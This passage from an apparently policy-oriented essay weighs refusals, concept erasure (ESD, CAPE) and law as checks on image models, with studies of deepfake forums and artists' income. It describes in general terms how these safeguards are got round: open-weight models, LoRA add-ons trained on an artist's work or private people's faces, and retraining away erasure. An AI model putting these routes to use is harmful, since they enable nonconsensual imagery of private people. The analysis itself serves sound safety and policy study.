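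The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale." Defenders of safeguards often make this comparison, and the safeguards probably explain much of the difference. But abuse of these tools would be less visible in any case, because neither publishes its pictures on a social network by default.

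### Users who were already committed

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people who had sought out sexual deepfakes on dedicated forums. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later after a service provider cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied both events by measuring activity on three other sites.

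To estimate what would have happened anyway, they built what statisticians call a synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted mix of other sexual sections on the same site that had followed the same path before the events. The estimated effect in week *t* is the gap between the two:

gap(t) = Y(t) − Σ w_j X_j(t)

Y(t) is the number of posts in the deepfake section, X_j(t) is the number in comparison section *j*, and the weights w_j come from the period before the events.

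On one site the researchers didn't name, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than its control and 111 more newly active contributors. A board for adult requests on 4chan, an anonymous forum, averaged about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of girlfriends, classmates and other private people. On the third site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while those tagged "celebrities" didn't change significantly.

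The rise on the first site began in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. AI tools were also improving throughout the period. The comparison sections weren't devoted to deepfakes, so ordinary growth in AI-made pornography could be mistaken for displacement. The study is good evidence that the two events did not reduce the activity, but weaker evidence that they caused it to grow.

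Neither event made an image model refuse anything, since MrDeepfakes was a place to share deepfakes and the Act's removal deadline for platforms was still a year away. These users had also already sought out a specialist forum, so their s is probably close to 1. It may be much lower for someone who joined a craze on X because it took only one sentence. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, and a refusal on a popular tool could stop much casual abuse without affecting the forums.

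### What artists have lost, and to whom

A rule against imitating living artists could help the painter of violet harbours keep a commission from a client who would otherwise use her name to generate an imitation, but not from a client who would accept a generic harbour.

*The New Art Forgers* (2025) reports that the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), so the sellers were using his reputation as well as his style. One case isn't enough to tell how common such imitation is or how much income artists lose to it.

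The larger studies measure general competition from AI. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses data on tens of millions of posts from Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. NovelAI released an image generator suited to that kind of art in October 2022. A month later, about 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-made. The share for comics was only 4%, because the generator had trouble keeping a character consistent from panel to panel. The researchers could therefore compare the change among illustrators with the change among comic artists, who used the same site in the same season but faced less competition from AI.

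After the release, illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer posts relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters because attention on Pixiv brings illustrators subscriptions and paid requests. Uploads fell most among people who drew the characters that AI users had posted in large numbers. This suggests that competition, and not only discouragement, contributed to the decline, but the competition was over drawing characters such as Pokémon rather than over personal styles.

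Goldberg and Lam found similar effects in a marketplace for images, according to a summary by Stanford's business school. After the marketplace admitted AI-made images, the total number for sale rose sharply, while the number made by people fell sharply. Buyers often preferred the AI images and benefited from the added competition.

Income data are less alarming so far. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) found little evidence that American artists' earnings fell in the short run, using data through 2023. Makridis interprets the results as an early shift in tasks more than immediate harm, and leaves open that losses could come later. His 2026 article, *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, reports that hours responded more than earnings. These data end before 4o image generation and cover artists of many kinds, so a collapse in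 one trade, such as book-cover illustration, could easily not show up in them. Artists' own accounts are worse than the earnings data. In an analysis of social media posts cited in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), artists reported lower income, fewer jobs and suspicion that their work was AI-made.

None of these studies measures how many commissions artists lost, or how much they cut their prices, as a result of people using their names in prompts. The claim that a living-artist rule protects incomes is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would need to compare artists whose names a popular tool began refusing with similar artists whose names it still accepted. Existing evidence suggests that competition from generated images can do considerable damage even when prompts don't name the artist.

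### Open-weight models and add-on files

Even if every large company refused prompts that named the painter, people could still use an open-weight model. The three that Sony AI tested refused nothing. They could also teach the model her style with an add-on file trained on her pictures.

The usual kind of add-on is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Retraining a whole grid W is expensive, so a LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two much thinner grids:

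W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and eight columns, and A might have eight rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 16,000 numbers. The file is so small that users can share it easily, and they can load it for one picture and remove it for the next.

Add-ons remove the protection that obscure artists otherwise have by supplying examples of their work that the model's training data lacked. They also supply missing examples of faces, which lets users generate images of private people as well as public figures.

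People exchange these files on sites such as Civitai. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) cites an earlier study of Civitai covering 87,000 models and two million images. Civitai began removing models that depict real people, and *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that people who make sexual deepfakes then turned to file-sharing services. The same paper argues that pressure on the services these communities depend on, including payment processors and model hosts, can still work. That seems reasonable for casual users, who are less likely to follow a file from one host to the next.

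### Removing a style from the model

Before publishing a model's parameters, a developer can try to remove the painter's style through a technique called concept erasure. This changes what the model itself can draw, so unlike a refusal, it doesn't depend on a check that a user can leave out.

ESD, an early method, trains the model to move away from the style whenever it receives the artist's name. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original diffusion model and asks it to predict the noise in an unfinished picture x twice, once with the painter's name, e(x, name), and once without it, e(x). The difference between them is what the name adds. The training target for the new model, when it receives the name, is

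target = e(x) − η [e(x, name) − e(x)]

where η sets the strength. If the frozen copy predicts 0.5 for some pixel without the name and 0.7 with it, and η is 1, the target is 0.3. Training repeats this over many noisy pictures until the name pushes the model away from the style instead of towards it. A negative prompt uses much the same subtraction while an image is being made, but ESD writes the result into the parameters.

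Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, argue that erasure works less neatly for artists' styles than for celebrities or objects. They took models from which a concept had been erased and copied the altered parts, one at a time, into the original model to see how much each contributed. A single part out of 16 accounted for an average of 72% of the effect for celebrities, compared with 26% for objects and 21% for artists' styles. A face may therefore be easier to remove cleanly than a style, though the researchers measured faces with a different detector, which could explain some of the gap.

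Erasure also damages pictures of other things. For each erased concept, the researchers checked eight closely related concepts, eight moderately related ones and eight distant ones. When they erased an object, the closely related concepts suffered 39% of the total damage and the distant ones 29%. When they erased an artist's style, the shares were 34.5% and 32.5%, close to the third that each group would suffer if relatedness made no difference. These percentages show how the damage was distributed but don't measure its size. Erasing the style of the painter of violet harbours could therefore spoil other painters' harbours as well as unrelated pictures, and a developer who tested only similar styles afterwards would miss much of the damage.

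Their alternative, CAPE, leaves the parameters alone and suppresses the style while the model draws. It starts with three requests. One asks for a harbour by the painter (A), another for a different subject by the same painter (P), and the last for the same harbour in another style (N). CAPE then looks for directions *u* in the model's internal features that score highly on

J(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

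Each Σ records how the features of two pictures vary together. Directions that A and P share increase the numerator and should reflect the painter. Directions that A and N share increase the denominator and should reflect the harbour, and λ sets how much they lower the score. CAPE keeps the 15 highest-scoring directions and subtracts part of them during generation, subtracting more in areas where the style is strong.

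The researchers tested it on seven artists' styles using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The table compares it with two erasure methods. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Change in texture | Change in CSD style features | Fall in match with the artist's style | Requested objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
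| ESD-x | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |

CAPE changed brushwork and texture the most and kept the requested objects slightly better than MACE did, but both erasure methods had a larger effect on the other two measures of style. Part of CAPE's effect may come simply from disturbing the picture. In a separate test, subtracting random directions lowered the match with the artist's style by 1.7 points, while subtracting CAPE's own directions lowered it by 2.7.

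In the researchers' examples, CAPE weakened Van Gogh's style even when the request described the style without naming him, which a name filter couldn't do. A company could run CAPE on its own servers as a milder alternative to refusal, if it could recognise which artist's style the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues expect it to work less well for artists known for composition or distorted figures than for those known for brushwork.

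Once a model's parameters are public, users can get around either approach. CAPE leaves the style in the model, so a user who downloads the model can produce the style by running it without CAPE. Erasure changes the parameters, but more training can change them again, and a LoRA trained on the painter's work can bring her style back. Erasure therefore makes the style harder to produce, much as a refusal does. It might stop people who type her name into a downloaded model and give up when the result looks wrong.

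### How displacement affects the three views

The case for requiring consent rests only partly on reducing harm. A company may decline to imitate living artists even if its competitors do, just as a gallery may refuse to sell imitations of a living painter that the shop next door sells. But supporters who say that a living-artist rule saves livelihoods don't yet have the evidence to show it. If most of the harm comes from general competition with AI images, paying artists for the use of their work in training would help them more than refusing requests that name them.

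People who would allow images of named people by default but block harmful ones can find support for the blocking in the Grok case. For sexualised pictures of real people, h is high, and s seems to have been low enough among casual users to make a block worthwhile. For cartoons and plain portraits of politicians, h is so small that refusing would prevent little harm even if nobody switched tools. It is less certain that refusing a swindler's request for a fake endorsement reduces harm, because he has money to gain and will probably try another tool, but the refusal would still inconvenience honest users very little.

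Open-weight models strengthen the case for relying on the law, since a rule about publishing or selling a picture applies however it was made. The forum study suggests that passing a law may change little until someone enforces it. Enforcement may be more practical than the number of images suggests. The Centre for Information Resilience examined posts collected on 7 January and found full or partial location data for 20 of the accounts that had most often used Grok to alter people's pictures. Some of the owners lived in places that already had laws against this. Prosecuting a few of the most prolific users could prevent a lot of public abuse. It would not help the painter, because she still has no legal claim to her style in the United States.
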